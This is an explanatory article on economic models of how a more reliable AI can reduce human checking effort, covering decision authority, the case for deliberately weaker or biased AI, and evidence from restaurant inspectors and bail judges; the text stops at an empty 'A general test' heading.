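# When more reliable AI lowers human effort, and the case for deliberately imperfect AI

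## What does it mean for reliable AI to crowd out human effort?

Crowding out is the drop in human effort caused by working with a better or more trusted AI. People have less to gain from checking an AI they can count on, so improving it can leave the final decisions no better, and sometimes worse. Psychologists who studied automated factories and cockpits described this problem in the early 1980s. Economists began to model it formally for AI around 2020, and some concluded that an employer might do well to choose an AI that is less accurate than the best available.

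Suppose a clerk checks invoices that an AI has read and coded, and the AI gets 99 of every 100 right. Checking an invoice properly takes a minute and always reveals any mistake, so the clerk spends 100 minutes, on average, to find one error. If the firm pays a bonus of 20 cents for each invoice that ends up correct, those 100 minutes of checking add only 20 cents to the clerk's pay. If the AI were right 90 times in 100, the clerk would find ten errors in the same time and earn an extra two dollars.

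The firm's costs are different from the clerk's. Suppose a wrong invoice costs the firm $300 and a minute of the clerk's time costs it 50 cents. Checking the whole batch then costs $50 and saves $300, so the firm wants the clerk to check every invoice, but the clerk has almost no reason to. A clerk who skims and clicks "approve" is not being foolish. If a wrong invoice cost only $30, checking the batch would cost the firm more than it saved, and skimming would be the better choice for the firm too. The problem arises when the person who decides how carefully to check bears only a small part of the cost of a mistake.

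Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal is the person or organisation that owns the outcome and, in the cases here, also chooses the AI, the workflow and who decides. The agent is the worker who decides with the AI or checks it, not an "AI agent" that acts by itself. Effort means attention, search or checking that is burdensome to the worker but raises the chance of a correct decision. The principal usually cannot observe it, because the log records the same click whether the worker read carefully or only glanced before approving. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) uses the standard term for the result, moral hazard, which means that the agent works less hard on the principal's project than on a project of their own. Its example is students who share one grade from a professor who cannot see who did what, and a very accurate AI is like a groupmate who gets nearly everything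 right.

Effort is a burden partly because it is tedious. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 student answers. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating.

How far a rational worker will go in deferring to the AI depends on a simple inequality. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, consider a person who can either accept the AI's answer or solve the case independently. The person does best to accept whenever

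P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

Here P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the person are right, γ is the person's reward for a correct final answer, β is the penalty for a wrong one, and λ is the effort of solving the case. If γ + β is 10 and λ is 1, a person who would be right 90% of the time should accept advice from an AI that is right 82% of the time. The person knows both accuracies, but the extra eight points would add only 0.8 to the expected payoff, less than the effort of 1. The largest accuracy gap at which the person should still accept the advice shrinks as the stakes rise, but the stakes in the formula are the worker's own. For the clerk they are 20 cents an invoice, compared with $300 for the firm.

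Two inputs are substitutes when more of one lowers the return to the other. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) derive this relation between human effort and AI quality in their model, but it need not hold for every AI. An AI that pointed the clerk to the three invoices most worth opening would make each minute of checking more productive, and might lead the clerk to check more.

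### Four quantities

Whether one AI is "better" than another depends on which of four things someone is measuring. The first is how often the human is right without any AI. The second is the AI's standalone accuracy, which is how often it is right when nobody intervenes. Benchmarks report this measure. The third is joint accuracy, which is how often the final decision of human and AI together is right. The fourth is the value of those decisions minus the effort that went into them.

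A small model shows how these come apart. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, let the AI err with probability p and let the worker catch an error with probability q, so that

joint accuracy = 1 − p(1 − q)

In the paper's simplest illustration, q equals the worker's effort e, on a scale from 0 to 1, and effort costs ½e². If we add a $4 bonus for each correct final decision and measure the cost of effort in dollars, an extra unit of effort earns the worker 4p and costs e at the margin. The worker therefore chooses e = 4p, so halving the AI's error rate p also halves effort.

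In this example, AI A is right 80% of the time, AI B is right 90% of the time, and the worker alone would be right 85% of the time. The bonus doesn't affect the last two rows because it only moves money from the firm to the worker.

| Per 100 decisions | AI A | AI B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, human alone | 85 | 85 |
| Correct, AI alone | 80 | 90 |
| Share of the AI's errors that the worker catches | 80% | 40% |
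| Correct, human and AI together | 96 | 94 |
| Cost of effort | $32 | $8 |
| Value after effort, if a correct decision is worth $4 | $352 | $368 |
| Value after effort, if a correct decision is worth $20 | $1,888 | $1,872 |

B is more accurate on its own, but A has higher joint accuracy. A yields two more correct decisions than B for $24 of extra effort, or $12 each, so A is the better choice only where a correct decision is worth more than $12.

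B wins at $4 because $4 is exactly the worker's bonus. When the person who chooses the effort bears the full stakes, a more accurate AI cannot leave them worse off in this model, because they could work as hard as before and get more right answers. If they work less instead, it is because they prefer to. The harm comes entirely from the difference between the worker's stake and the principal's.

The same arithmetic also limits the case for a worse AI. If the AI's standalone accuracy rises to 95%, joint accuracy climbs back to 96%. At 99% standalone accuracy, joint accuracy is just above 99%, although the worker now catches only 4% of the remaining errors. The problem arises at intermediate accuracy, where the worker relaxes but the AI still makes too many errors to be left unchecked.

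### When a person can add anything

All of this assumes that effort does some good. In the formula of Yin and colleagues it always does, because the worker never turns a right answer into a wrong one. Real people do. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, record for each case whether the unaided human, the AI and the final decision were right. If the final decision follows human and AI wherever they agree, then it follows from these definitions that

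joint accuracy − standalone accuracy = share of cases rescued − share of cases spoiled

A rescue is a case where the human was right, the AI was wrong and the human's view prevailed. A spoiled case is one where the human's view prevailed even though the human was wrong and the AI was right. More human effort helps the principal only if it adds more rescues than spoiled cases.

A human might catch an AI's mistake for two reasons. The human may have information that the AI lacks. Athey and colleagues give the examples of a driver who meets an unusual layout around roadworks and a hiring manager who notices something about an applicant that is not on the CV. Psychologists call these "broken leg" cases, after Paul Meehl's example of a man who goes to the cinema every week. Any statistical rule would predict that he will go this week, but an observer who knows he has just broken his leg would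 not. Or the human may have no extra information but make different mistakes from the AI, and so catch some of the AI's by checking its work.

A person and an AI add less to each other's decisions when they have the same information. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, measure an AI's value to a person by how much it improves on the best decision that person could make with what they already know. This can be far less than the AI's value alone if both have read the same test results. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that, on a range of real-world forecasting benchmarks, current models do not naturally have the pattern of errors needed for joint gains, and that prompting them towards it had limited effect. A principal using such models could get people to be much more vigilant and still see little improvement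 in decisions.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the best-known evidence on joint accuracy. It pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and found that, on average, humans and AI together did better than the human alone but worse than the better of the two alone. In one study, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, while together they reached 90%. In the same study, with the same interface, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time and the AI was again 73% accurate, but together they reached only 69%. Across the pooled experiments, the combination generally beat the better of the two when that was the human and fell short when it was the AI.

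Those losses are weak evidence of crowding out. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at telling when to overrule it, which can cause losses even when people make a full effort. To show crowding out, a study has to vary the quality of the AI and measure effort directly, for instance by recording the time people spend on each case. Campagner and colleagues come somewhat closer with what they call a "dominance trap". In their seven clinical case studies, a large advantage for the AI could erode the human corrections that a joint gain depends on.

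Where the human cannot add anything, crowding out costs nothing and the sensible course is to let the AI decide.

### What "imperfect AI" can mean

Proposals to hold an AI back so that people keep making an effort change different things, and they are easy to confuse.

The simplest kind of deliberate imperfection is lower accuracy, where the principal supplies an AI that fails more often than it has to. In Yin and colleagues' model, a failing AI gives a wrong answer, which the worker has to notice. In Athey and colleagues' model, a less reliable AI more often finds no answer, which is hard to overlook. Because the failures differ, a result from one model may not hold in the other.

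A biased AI's errors lean in a particular direction. If they lean against what the worker wants, the worker has a motive to step in that they wouldn't have if the AI were merely inaccurate. In the strict sense, AI is deliberately imperfect only when someone makes or keeps it less accurate or more biased than it could be, in order to raise human effort.

A principal can also withhold or blur the AI's advice without making the AI itself less reliable, either by showing recommendations only in some cases or by replacing a precise probability with "high" or "low". This can help even when laziness isn't the problem. Amin and colleagues find that hiding a fairly weak AI's advice can be best when the advice rests partly on facts the person already has, but the person treats it as independent evidence and so counts those facts twice.

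Finally, autonomy is how much the AI may do before a person acts. An AI agent that drafts a payment and waits for approval can be as accurate as one that sends the money. Reducing autonomy changes the worker's job but doesn't have to affect the quality of the advice.

### From control rooms to contracts

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about process plants and flight decks, where automatic systems did the routine work and an operator stood by in case of trouble. She observed that operators will not monitor such a system effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not fix this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also doubted that operators could judge which of a computer's decisions to accept if it had been installed because human judgement was not good enough. Her last irony is that the most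 successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the greatest spending on operator training.

Her explanation differs from the economists' in a way that affects which remedies could work. Citing studies of vigilance, she held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, a limit that bonuses cannot remove. In the economic models, the worker could look harder but chooses not to, so rewards, rules or a different AI can change the choice. Both causes probably operate in most jobs, but nobody has established how much each contributes.

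People often suggested countering lapses of vigilance by artificially increasing the number of events an operator has to respond to. Bainbridge wrote that doing this by making the computer fail more often, the remedy the later models would support, would be a mistake because the operator would stop trusting the computer. She cited a study in which computer aid made performance worse because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer only added to the workload.

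Athey and colleagues revived the idea in 2020, using a theory of authority from the economics of organisations to find conditions under which a principal gains from a less reliable AI. In a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, professional recruiters with a less accurate AI outperformed recruiters with a better one, as HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* recounts. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon then studied pay and found that motivating people to oversee an AI can become harder and more expensive as it grows more reliable, according to Wharton's summary, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) repeats the argument that an organisation may rationally limit its investment in AI reliability where the information people gather for themselves is valuable enough.

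## How does the right to decide change how hard people work?

Athey and colleagues adapted their theory from Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), which models when a boss should let a subordinate decide. Aghion and Tirole found that a subordinate may try less hard when the boss knows more. They distinguish formal authority, the recognised right to make the final decision, from real authority, the effective control over that decision, which goes to whoever has the information that others follow. For example, a company's shareholders have formal authority over the board, but the board may defer to the top executives, who often approve whatever the divisions propose.

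### A boss and a subordinate

In the model, a principal and a worker can carry out one project or none, and at first all the projects look the same to both. One project is best for the principal and yields a profit of B. Another is best for the worker and yields a private benefit of b, which could be a perk, useful experience, a chance to show ability or an easier job. The principal gets αB if the worker's best project is carried out, and the worker gets βb if the principal's is.

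α and β measure congruence, and each is above 0 and at most 1. When α is 1, the principal loses nothing by letting an informed worker choose, and when β is 1, the worker loses nothing if an informed principal chooses. The two can differ widely. To adapt an example from Athey and colleagues, a truck driver might want to go through a friend's town for lunch. The detour might lose the firm only a few minutes (a high α), while the driver cares a great deal about the lunch (a low β).

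Some projects are so bad that neither the worker nor the principal would choose a project without knowing the payoffs, and learning them takes effort. A worker who makes effort e learns the payoffs of all the projects with probability e, and otherwise learns nothing. This effort places a burden g(e) on the worker, and each additional unit of effort adds more to the burden than the last. The principal can also take on a burden to learn the payoffs with probability E.

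Suppose the principal has formal authority. A principal who has learned the payoffs picks their own favourite, whatever the worker recommends. A principal who has learned nothing approves the worker's proposal, because αB is better than no project and a guess could be disastrous. The worker then has real authority without formal authority. Effort therefore pays off for the worker only when the principal has learned nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E, and the worker does best to stop where

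(1 − E)b = g′(e)

The left side is the worker's average gain from a little more effort, and g′(e) is the added burden of that effort. When the principal is better informed, E is higher, so the left side is smaller and the worker puts in less effort.

This doesn't apply to all supervision. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with the monitoring of tax evasion or embezzlement, where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong and closer inspection makes people behave better. By the same reasoning, an AI that audits expense claims could make staff more careful, while one that recommends which supplier to use could make them search less, because its information replaces theirs.

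The worker has more reason to search if the principal hands over formal authority. A promise not to interfere would be less convincing, since a principal who knew of a more profitable project would be tempted to impose it. But an informed worker with formal authority picks their own favourite even when the principal knows of a more profitable one. Aghion and Tirole call this the loss of control, and the principal has to weigh it against the gain in initiative. Pay plays no part in this trade-off because their basic model assumes the worker doesn't respond to money.

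The right to decide also affects what people tell each other. Suppose the worker knows something that would make it easier for the principal to learn the payoffs. If the principal has the final say, the worker gains from sharing it only when β is greater than e. Otherwise the worker does better to keep quiet and hope the principal has to rely on the worker's proposal. A worker who has the final say can share the information without this risk, because the principal can then only use what they learn to make suggestions.

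### An AI in the boss's place

Athey and colleagues keep the projects but replace the principal's own learning with an AI of capability E. With probability E, the AI identifies every project's payoff at no extra cost and picks the principal's favourite. Otherwise it finds nothing. The principal first gives the right to decide to either the human or the AI. The human, who knows E, then chooses how much effort to make. The one without the right to decide reports what it has found, and the other chooses. Under "AI authority", the AI's choice stands whenever it has one. Otherwise, the principal accepts the human's recommendation.

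| | Human authority | AI authority |
|---|---|---|
| Principal's payoff | eαB + (1 − e)EB | EB + (1 − E)eαB |
| Human's payoff | eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e) | Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e) |
| Human's effort solves | (1 − Eβ)b = g′(e) | (1 − E)b = g′(e) |

The human works harder when they have the right to decide because their discoveries affect the choice more often. Under AI authority, a discovery matters only if the AI has found nothing. It also matters under human authority when the AI has succeeded, because the human can replace the AI's choice, worth βb to them, with their own, worth b. This adds E(1 − β)b to the return on effort, which is the difference between the two conditions in the last row.

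The right to decide motivates people only to the extent that they would dislike the AI's choice. Someone who would be just as happy with that choice (β = 1) works equally hard whether or not they have the right to decide. As the AI improves, the return to effort falls more slowly when the human has the final say than when the AI does. Miller (2020), writing for Stanford's business school, quotes Athey as saying it can make sense to leave people in charge even where the AI would decide better, because that "motivates them to pay attention".

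For example, suppose the cost of effort is ½e², so that g′(e) = e, and that b = B = 1, α = 0.9, β = 0.8 and E = 0.5. The human's effort is then 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6 under human authority and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 under AI authority.

| Who has learned the payoffs | Human authority: how often | Human authority: principal gets | AI authority: how often | AI authority: principal gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 30% | 0.9 | 25% | 1 |
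| Only the human | 30% | 0.9 | 25% | 0.9 |
| Only the AI | 20% | 1 | 25% | 1 |
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 25% | 0 |
| Average | | 0.74 | | 0.725 |

The principal does slightly better by letting the human decide. If effort had stayed at 0.5, moving authority from the AI to the human would have lowered the principal's payoff by 0.025, because in the quarter of cases where both knew the payoffs, the human would have chosen an option that gave the principal 0.9 instead of 1. But effort rises by 0.1. Each unit of effort gives the principal 0.9 instead of the AI's average of 0.5, so the extra effort adds 0.04, for a net gain of 0.015.

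If β is 1 instead, the ranking reverses. Effort is 0.5 under both arrangements, so a principal who gives the human authority gives up control without getting any extra effort. The principal gets 0.70 with human authority and 0.725 with AI authority. With the other numbers unchanged, the two arrangements tie at β = 0.875.

The table also shows how often real authority differs from formal authority. When the human has formal authority, the AI's recommendation still determines the decision in the 20% of cases where only the AI has learned anything. When the AI has formal authority, the human has real authority in the 25% of cases where the AI has learned nothing.

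In the model, the human searches for their own favourite, so their extra effort benefits the principal only through α. One of Athey's examples in Miller's article is a hiring manager who prefers candidates who look like them. An unbiased AI might motivate such a manager to read every application, but the manager would be reading to make a case for a candidate who looks like them. If the firm lets the AI overrule the manager, the manager's bias no longer decides who gets the job, but the manager has little reason to read the applications.

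### When the AI should have the final say

The general condition follows from the two payoffs. Write e_H for effort under human authority and e_AI for effort under AI authority. After collecting terms, the principal gets [E + (α − E)e_H]B when the human decides and [E + α(1 − E)e_AI]B when the AI does. If α is greater than E, AI authority is at least as good whenever

(1 − E) / (1 − E/α) ≥ e_H / e_AI

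The left side grows as the human's favourite becomes worse for the principal. The right side measures how much harder the human works when they have the final say. In the example, the left side is 1.125 and the right side is 1.2, so the human should decide.

If α is no greater than E, the AI should always have authority. The human's favourite is then worth no more to the principal than what the AI delivers on average, so extra effort from a human who decides doesn't help them. Aghion and Tirole similarly argue that a human boss who already knows a subject very well should keep the decision, and they predict that companies will keep decisions in their areas of core competence.

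How much effort responds to incentives matters as well. Athey and colleagues illustrate this with the cost function g(e) = e^(1+γ)/(1+γ), where a higher γ means that effort responds less to a given change in its return. Since g′(e) is then e^γ, the first-order conditions give

e_H / e_AI = ((1 − Eβ) / (1 − E))^(1/γ)

The 2020 working paper prints this ratio upside down, with γ in place of 1/γ as the exponent, and concludes that the AI should decide so long as γ is not too high. In fact, the principal should favour AI authority when γ is high, because the right to decide then adds little effort. Taken literally, the printed formula would imply that AI authority is better whenever α is greater than E, even in the example above, where the principal does better with human authority.

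| γ | Effort, human authority | Effort, AI authority | Principal gets, human authority | Principal gets, AI authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.644 | 0.613 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.740 | 0.725 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.810 | 0.818 |

With the other numbers unchanged, the AI should take over once γ passes about 1.55. The error affects only the special case. It doesn't change the broader result that Athey and colleagues state in the abstract of the published article, that a principal who wants effort from the human is more likely to give the human authority.

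The case for giving AI the final say is stronger when the AI is more capable, though the working paper's argument for this also needs correcting. Athey and colleagues give the advantage of AI over human authority as (1 − α)(1 − 2E)B. For β = 1 and a quadratic cost of effort, this expression is the rate at which the advantage changes as E rises. The advantage itself is (1 − α)E(1 − E)B, which is never negative, so in that case the human should never have the final say. With β at 0.8 and α at 0.9, human authority is better when E is below 0.8, and AI authority is better when E is above 0.8. Whether the principal might then want to hold E down is a separate question.

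These results assume that a human who has learned nothing will follow the AI. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider an exception, in which the human already knows of an option that suits them but harms the principal, such as a comfortable routine, and that is worth more to them than βb. A human with the final say can fall back on this option and ignore any recommendation, so they have less reason to search for something better. If the fallback were worth 0.85 to the human in the example, their effort would be 0.15 under human authority, compared with 0.5 under AI authority. Aghion and Tirole suggest that the principal rule out the harmful option in advance or keep a veto for such cases.

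### Inspectors and judges who can overrule an algorithm

In February and March 2016, a large American city piloted algorithmic recommendations for its restaurant inspectors, who had long relied on their own judgement. The inspectors were supposed to visit every establishment at least twice a year but had time for only 40% of them, so their choice of which to visit mattered. Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues advised on the design of the pilot and analysed the results in *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (2022).

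Each inspector first ranked the restaurants they intended to visit. The city then added the top choices of two algorithms. One averaged each restaurant's past violations, and the other was a machine-learning model that also used data from the review site Yelp. Inspectors received the combined list in random order and were asked to work down it. The city told them it had used data to find the additional restaurants but didn't mention algorithms, so a dislike of algorithms probably doesn't explain what they did.

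Both algorithms picked better targets than the inspectors. The city scored each violation from one point for a minor defect to five for a serious risk of food-borne illness. Restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked highly averaged 6.8 points when inspected, and those the algorithms had ranked highly averaged about five points more. The simple average did about as well as the machine-learning model, although the sample was too small to rule out a large difference.

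Inspectors mostly went where they had planned to go. They visited 58% of the restaurants that only they had ranked in the top 20, but just 27% of those that only the machine-learning model had ranked there and 29% of those from the simple average. Nearly all the inspectors favored their own choices.

Inspectors most often told city staff that they had not followed the recommendations because these took no account of distance. But Glaeser and colleagues found that an uninspected restaurant on the algorithms' lists was often closer than the one the inspector went to next. The inspectors also did not do significantly better at reaching overdue, more popular or more dangerous restaurants. The researchers tentatively suggest that the inspectors were following rules of thumb. Inspectors believed, for instance, that older businesses had more violations, and the restaurants they put first had been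 open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 1.7 and 3.2 years for the two algorithms' choices.

This is quite different from human authority in the model, where people know whether they have learned anything and overrule the AI only when they have found an option they like better. The inspectors seem to have overruled good recommendations because they trusted their own judgment too much. A principal facing that problem loses more by delegating than α alone implies, and more effort won't necessarily help if people put it into checking restaurants picked by their rules of thumb.

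The pilot provides evidence about the loss of control but hardly any about initiative. Glaeser and colleagues measured which restaurants inspectors chose and what they found there, not how hard they worked, and the city had no comparison group of inspectors required to follow the list. An inspector sent to a particular restaurant still has to look carefully in the kitchen, and might do so less willingly after losing the right to choose. The size of the algorithms' advantage is also uncertain, because inspectors visited only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on their lists and nobody knows how clean the others were.

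Glaeser and colleagues also interviewed managers at 29 inspection departments, covering 37 American cities. Every department left the final choice to its inspectors. Managers generally justified this by what inspectors know, such as that restaurants near a baseball stadium get busier as the season approaches, and by their ability to balance several goals. They did not usually cite motivation, the main reason for human authority in Athey and colleagues' model. At one department that offered algorithmic recommendations, 39% of the 36 inspectors never used them. Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) extended the interviews to 55 departments in the published version of the study, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, and again found that better predictions had not led to better decisions. They attribute the overrides partly to inspectors' attempts to serve the organisation's other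 goals, but these attempts did not improve outcomes.

American bail judges also have the final say over an algorithm's recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* reports that 90% of the judges in its setting did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. A court that gave every judge the same authority would therefore either keep the majority's worse decisions or lose the minority's better ones. Athey and colleagues' model allows the principal to make decision rights depend on anything that everyone can observe, which could include a judge's record of overrides. But a court can compile that record only if it first lets judges override the algorithm for a while.

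An algorithm's recommendations can sway judges even though the judges have the formal authority to decide. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that recommendations of leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 50% in marginal cases. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a recommendation carries weight because of the information behind it. Albright's results point to a further reason, which is that if a released defendant is then arrested for a violent crime, the judge's reputation suffers less when the algorithm had also advised leniency. Because some judges followed this advice more than others, lenient recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores.

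## Why might a principal prefer a worse AI than the best available?

A more capable AI finds the principal's best option more often, but it also gives the human less reason to look for it. Athey and colleagues ask when the loss of human effort can outweigh the AI's better performance, so that a principal would turn down a better AI even if it were free. Their Proposition 1 gives two conditions, and if either holds, the principal would not turn down the better AI.

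One condition is that α is low enough. If the human's favourite option is worth little to the principal, the principal loses little when the human stops looking for it.

The other is that effort doesn't respond too strongly to the AI. Formally,

g′(e) / [g″(e)(1 − e)] ≤ 1

where e is effort under AI authority and g″(e) is how fast the burden of an extra unit of effort rises. The formula is easiest to understand when α is 1, so that the principal is just as happy with the human's choice as with the AI's. The principal then loses out only when both fail, which happens with probability (1 − E)(1 − e). A better AI lowers the first factor, and crowding out raises the second. The condition says that when the AI's failure rate falls by 1%, the human's must rise by no more than 1%.

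Suppose the AI fails 50% of the time and the human 20%, so both fail in 10% of cases. If a new AI fails only 40% of the time, the principal gains as long as the human's failure rate stays below 25%. But if the human relaxes and fails 30% of the time, both fail in 12% of cases, and the principal is worse off with the better AI. The danger is greatest with people who are good at the job, because someone who fails only 2% of the time can double that rate by relaxing slightly.

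### No AI or the best one

To see how large the loss can be, take the quadratic cost ½e² again, set B to 1 and give the AI the final say. Effort is then (1 − E)b, and the principal gets

E + αb(1 − E)²

The first term comes from the AI's successes. The second comes from the human, who matters only when the AI finds nothing, which happens with probability 1 − E. The human then has an answer with probability (1 − E)b, and that answer gives the principal α. The table uses α = 0.9 and b = 1, with β = 0.8 for the last column.

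| AI capability, E | Human's effort, AI authority | Principal gets, AI authority | Principal gets, human authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1.00 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.725 | 0.740 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.836 | 0.836 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.952 | 0.938 |

An AI that finds the best option half the time leaves the principal much worse off than no AI. Under AI authority, the principal breaks even at E = 2 − 1/(αb), which is about 0.89 here, and is worse off with any AI below that than with none.

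The principal's payoff dips as the AI starts to improve only if the human working alone is worth more than half as much to the principal as a perfect AI would be. The human working alone gives the principal αb, and a small increase in E changes the principal's payoff at the rate 1 − 2αb(1 − E). At E = 0, this rate is negative only if αb is above 1/2.

The table shows an extreme case in which b = 1, so the human never fails when working alone. If b is 0.7, the human alone succeeds 70% of the time and the principal gets 0.63 without an AI. Adding an AI never lowers the payoff below 0.603, and any AI with E above about 0.41 is better than none. If b is 0.5, every improvement in the AI helps.

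The slope also rises steadily as E increases, which makes the payoff convex in E, so its highest point over any range is at one of the ends. A principal who can choose any capability up to the best available should therefore take either no AI or the best one, never a slightly weakened one. Suppose the best AI available has E = 0.8. The principal would do better without it, getting 0.9 instead of 0.836. But weakening it to 0.75 would lower the payoff to 0.806, because effort would rise only from 0.2 to 0.25 and would matter only in the quarter of cases where the AI found nothing.

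Athey and colleagues conclude from this example that the principal may want to reduce the AI's reliability to encourage more effort. Any such reduction should go all the way to zero, because the principal's payoff under AI authority is convex in E. The payoff is also convex under human authority, and for a principal who picks the better arrangement at each level of E. The result under AI authority doesn't require a quadratic cost. With the cost function e^(1+γ)/(1+γ) from the previous section, the principal gets E + αb^(1/γ)(1 − E)^(1+1/γ), which is convex for every positive γ as long as effort stays below its maximum of 1.

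A firm in this position would keep its people working without AI until the AI passed the break-even point, then switch to the best version it could get, rather than adopt AI gradually as it improved.

### When a middling AI is best

An AI of intermediate quality can be best only if human effort reaches its maximum. Suppose the human cares twice as much about finding their favourite, so b is 2, while α is still 0.9. The human now makes the maximum effort of 1 whenever E is 0.5 or less. Making the AI worse than that can't raise effort further and only takes away good recommendations.

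| AI capability, E | Human's effort, AI authority | Principal gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1.0 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.950 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.862 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.918 |

A principal whose best available AI has E = 0.9 would now gain by weakening it to 0.5. Weakening it only slightly would be a mistake, since the payoff at 0.85 is about 0.89. Once an AI with E above about 0.944 is available, the principal should use it at full strength.

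The ceiling doesn't have to be sharp. In their general model, Athey and colleagues assume that the burden of extra effort grows without limit as effort nears its maximum of 1, but the quadratic cost doesn't satisfy this assumption. One cost function that meets all their assumptions has g′(e) = 0.1√(e/(1 − e)). With α = 0.95 and b = 1, the principal gets 0.941 with no AI, 0.958 at E = 0.6 and 0.948 at E = 0.9. The middling AI is therefore the best of these three options, although the gain is tiny.

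An employer who wanted to use this result would need to know how staff effort changes as the AI improves. The result applies only if staff work at close to full effort alongside a mediocre AI and relax only as it becomes good. If their effort instead falls steadily from the first improvement, as in the first table, a mediocre AI is the worst choice.

A principal might also prefer a weaker AI for a reason unrelated to effort. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes research by Moehring in which a slightly weaker AI can improve a team's performance if it was trained on information independent of what the human already sees. A firm would choose such an AI because it makes different mistakes from the firm's staff.

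### Bias that the human dislikes

Lowering E restores effort, but the principal then has less to fall back on when the human fails. Bias can avoid part of this loss. Suppose an AI that has learned the payoffs picks the principal's favourite option with probability μ, and otherwise picks one that gives the principal ᾱB and the human β̄b, with ᾱ ≤ α and β̄ ≤ β. A lower μ means more bias.

If the AI has the final say, bias does nothing for effort. The human's search pays off only when the AI finds nothing, and bias doesn't change how often that happens. If the human has the final say, the alternative to a successful search is accepting the AI's recommendation, so a less attractive recommendation makes searching more worthwhile. Effort then solves

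[1 − E(μβ + (1 − μ)β̄)]b = g′(e)

In the truck example, a route planner might choose slightly longer routes that avoid every place where the driver likes to stop. A driver who could overrule the planner would then have a reason to plan the trip themselves.

The next table uses α = 0.9, β = 0.8, b = 0.8 and E = 0.5, with the quadratic cost. The biased AI always picks an option worth 0.8 to the principal (ᾱ = 0.8) and very little to the human (β̄ = 0.1), never the principal's favourite.

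| | Human's effort | Principal gets |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.80 | 0.720 |
| Unbiased AI, AI authority | 0.40 | 0.680 |
| Unbiased AI, human authority | 0.48 | 0.692 |
| Biased AI, AI authority | 0.40 | 0.580 |
| Biased AI, human authority | 0.76 | 0.780 |

Of the two AIs, only the biased one is better for the principal than having no AI, and only when the human has the final say. The human still works almost as hard as they would alone, and when they fail, the AI often offers something acceptable to the principal.

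This works only if the bias hurts the human enough relative to the principal. With a quadratic cost and B = 1, a small amount of bias pays when

(β − β̄)b(α − E) > (1 − e)(1 − ᾱ)

where e is effort under human authority without bias. The left side reflects the gain from extra effort, and the right side the loss when the human has found nothing and accepts a worse recommendation. (A footnote in the 2020 working paper has a different right side, which doesn't follow from the payoffs it states.)

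As the AI improves, the advantage disappears. At E = 0.9 the biased AI gives the principal 0.851 under human authority, while an unbiased AI with the final say gives 0.907. The advantage also depends on the human knowing about the bias and still following the AI when they have no better idea. If the driver is so annoyed by the route planner that they ignore it, the principal is back at 0.72, the same as having no AI.

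### Four types of AI

Athey and colleagues combine the two choices, who decides and whether the principal wants a better AI, into four types.

| Type | Who has the final say | What the principal wants | When this is best, according to Athey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement AI | AI | A better AI | The AI is close to perfect and has little bias |
| Augmentation AI | Human | A better AI | The AI is fairly weak, the human's choices suit the principal, and effort responds little to the AI |
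| Unreliable AI | AI | A less capable AI than is possible | The AI is fairly strong, the human's choices suit the principal less well, and effort responds strongly |
| Antagonistic AI | Human | An AI biased against the human's wishes | The AI is fairly weak, the human's choices suit the principal, and effort responds strongly |

Most people who give staff an AI tool have augmentation in mind. If α is 0.9, β is 0.8 and b is 0.5, the principal gets 0.45 from the human alone. Adding an AI with E = 0.3 raises this to 0.528 if the human decides and to 0.521 if the AI does. Improving the AI further also helps, because this human fails so often alone that the AI's successes are worth more than the lost effort.

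Unreliable AI is the hardest type to justify. The AI has the final say partly because the human's choices don't suit the principal well, but by Proposition 1, a principal who places little enough value on those choices always wants a better AI. So α has to be low enough for the AI to decide but high enough for the human's effort to be worth protecting. Effort also has to have something like the ceiling described above, or the principal would do better with no AI at all.

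An AI's type depends on the people who use it as well as on the software. The same AI could be an augmentation AI for a new employee who often fails alone, but lead an expert to stop trying. Athey and colleagues also suggest that the type the principal chooses should affect how the AI is trained. A replacement AI might need data from repeated experiments, while an antagonistic one could benefit from records of which outcomes people dislike.

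### A general test

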